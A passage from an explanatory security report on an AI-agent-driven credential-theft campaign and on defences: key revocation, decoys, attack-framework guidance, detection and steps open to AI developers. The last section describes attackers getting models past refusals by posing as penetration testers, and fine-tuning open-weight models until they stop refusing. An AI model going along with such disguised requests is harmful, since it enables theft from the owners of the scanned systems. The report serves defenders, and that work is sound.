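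Short-lived keys therefore work best against a thief who steals keys and decides later what to do with them. It is unknown whether the attacker in this case worked this way. Many of the stolen credentials may also have been hard for their owners to make temporary, because people keep passwords for years and some outside services issue only long-lasting keys.

### Cancelling stolen keys automatically

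The owner of a stolen key, or the service that issued it, can revoke the key so that it no longer works. Doing this by hand is slow because somebody has to discover the theft, work out which keys the thief could have seen, and install replacements without breaking the programs that depend on them.

Software can do much of this faster if something alerts it. Some services search public code for strings that look like their own keys and cancel any they find. Others react when a key is used from an unexpected place, such as another company's cloud when only one server in Dublin has used it before. An owner can also put a decoy key in the same file as the real ones. No legitimate program uses the decoy, so any attempt to use it means someone has copied the file, and the software can replace every key in it.

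Decoys are particularly suitable for this kind of attack, because agents that harvest everything are likely to take the decoy too. Searching public code would probably not have helped, as there is no sign that the attacker published the credentials. The other two methods detect a theft only when the attacker tries a key, so neither would have raised an alarm if the attacker had stored the keys without using them.

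False alarms are a serious drawback. If a shop's software wrongly cancels the key for its payment company, the shop can't take money until a new key is in place. Owners can reduce this risk by having the software install and test the new key before it cancels the old one, but this gives a real thief a little more time.

Canceling stolen credentials can't retrieve data that a thief has already copied. Changing a password doesn't always end open sessions, so the owner may have to cancel the login tokens separately.

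### Advice written for agent frameworks

On 30 October, Mandiant and GTIG published guidance on dealing with what Google called "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. Its opening presents those attacks as a continuation of the trend in Google's September report, which disclosed the six-hour campaign.

ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands that several agents carry out. Its developer intended it for authorised security tests, according to the FBI, but criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August. Google's November report linked two open-source frameworks of the same type, CAIRN and PentAGI, to activity against US aerospace and Asian organisations.

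The published version of ARTEX can't have been behind the six-hour campaign, because its developer released it in July 2026, after the quarter in which the theft took place. But advice about ARTEX still largely applies, because CISA found that such frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing.

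CISA's alert, which lists Google's guidance among its resources, recommends the stronger logins, limited permissions, traffic monitoring and prompt patching that would have been relevant to this case. It also covers what to do once an attack is under way, and most of that advice applies to the first victim:

- Name the people who may take emergency action, and agree on the actions and test them in advance. Someone on duty at night could then have disconnected the attacker's programs without waiting for a manager.
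- Send logs to a separate system that an intruder can't alter. This would not have prevented any theft, but it could have preserved the list of systems the agents broke into.
- Practise collecting evidence quickly. Investigators with a complete copy of the attacker's files would have had a better chance of identifying the owners of the credentials and warning them.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that best practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is probably true of each individual attack, but an organisation with thousands of systems has to apply the practice to all of them, and agents that search exhaustively need to find only one it missed.

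### Noisy traces and little time to read them

Otto reports that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. A careful human intruder may spend a day studying a network and then run three commands, while an agent can try everything that might work, and each failed attempt can add a line to a log. The FBI records ARTEX sending more than 500 requests to a website in search of hidden folders. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by Huntress, a security company that investigated several such attacks, describes more than 270 commands in an hour. The tool also left recognisable text that defenders can search for.

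Recognisable text helps detect only the tool that produces it, so it would not have revealed a framework the attacker had just built from a chatbot and some files. A high volume of activity is a more general sign. Google has not described the traces left by the six-hour campaign, but a scan that yielded thousands of credentials must have made a great many connections.

This advantage may not last. Martin reports that the NCSC has warned that future frameworks could prioritise stealth. An attacker could tell the agents to work slowly and stop after a few failures. That would slow the attack, so criminals in a hurry may not bother while organisations keep missing noisy attacks.

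Detecting an attack also does little good if it ends before anyone responds. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and Zorz writes that people alone can't respond in time to a theft completed within minutes. Roth adds that deciding to take a working system offline can take an hour, even though an alert may arrive in seconds.

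The first victim could have taken an hour to respond and still been in time if the alarm had come early in the campaign. Its bigger problem may have been that nobody was watching. The owner of a scanned server, however, may have had only seconds to react.

Automatic responses can close that gap. Software could block a server's outgoing traffic as soon as the server contacts a thousand unfamiliar addresses, then let a person decide what to do next. This is safer than shutting down the whole cloud account, but a false alarm would still interrupt whatever the server was doing.

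More ambitious systems would let AI agents investigate and respond by themselves. The NCSC's David Chismon considers these too immature to rely on, according to Martin, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that errors do more harm to defenders. An attacker with thousands of targets loses little if an agent crashes one server, whereas a defender's agent that crashes a hospital's booking system disrupts the service it was meant to protect.

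### What AI developers can do

The company that develops a model can try to stop a customer's attack that the victims can't see. Developers do this mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, checking how customers use them, and closing the accounts of those who break the rules.

It is difficult for a model to refuse the right requests because attackers and professional testers ask for the same things. A tester hired to check a company's defences also needs the model to scan for flaws and try stolen passwords. An attacker can claim to be such a tester, and the instruction files could have contained that claim. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek models, partly because these showed no observable guardrails when a request appeared to be for penetration testing.

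Monitoring an account's activity as a whole can catch misuse that is hard to spot in any single request. A request to fix a scanning program is unremarkable by itself, but hundreds of requests from one account that together scan strangers' servers and sort their passwords form a suspicious pattern. Automated checks could flag this pattern within minutes, while a human review the next day would be too late to stop a six-hour campaign.

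Closing an account does little to stop attackers who have others. Mitchell reports that they steal access to paid AI services, and the NCSC also mentions illegal resellers. An attacker who loses one account may have bought several more. When a developer closes a stolen account, it also cuts off the legitimate owner.

Google says it shares its findings with security and AI researchers and strengthens its products' safeguards. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company discovered a zero-day exploit, probably built with AI, before an attacker could use it widely, which may have prevented a large attack. Google also disabled the assets of the alleged China-linked group that had sought Gemini's help. That group wanted agents that could observe a target, reason about what to do and work in unpredictable environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

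Those steps concerned other operations. No report of the six-hour campaign mentions Google or any other AI company refusing a request, closing an account or interrupting the agents.

None of the three tools works well on an open-weight model that attackers run themselves. Its developer can't check the requests and has no account to close. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but people who have downloaded it can train it further until it stops refusing. Releasing a safer version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

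ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions remained available. By early November, the FBI says, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. ARTEX has no model of its own and can switch between commercial and open ones, so an attacker who loses access to one can connect another. The operators of exploit_agent also used both commercial and open models.

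Running a capable model privately takes expensive hardware, so cloud customers can make it somewhat harder for attackers by restricting access to theirs. ITPro describes one group that hosted its own model in compromised cloud environments during attacks on US medical facilities. An organisation that doesn't need powerful graphics processors can block its accounts from starting them. Attackers can still rent the hardware elsewhere or use a smaller model.

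The model used in the six-hour campaign has not been publicly identified, so outsiders can't tell whether its developer could have blocked the requests. If the attacker ran an open model, only the owner of the hijacked cloud and the owners of the vulnerable systems could have intervened.
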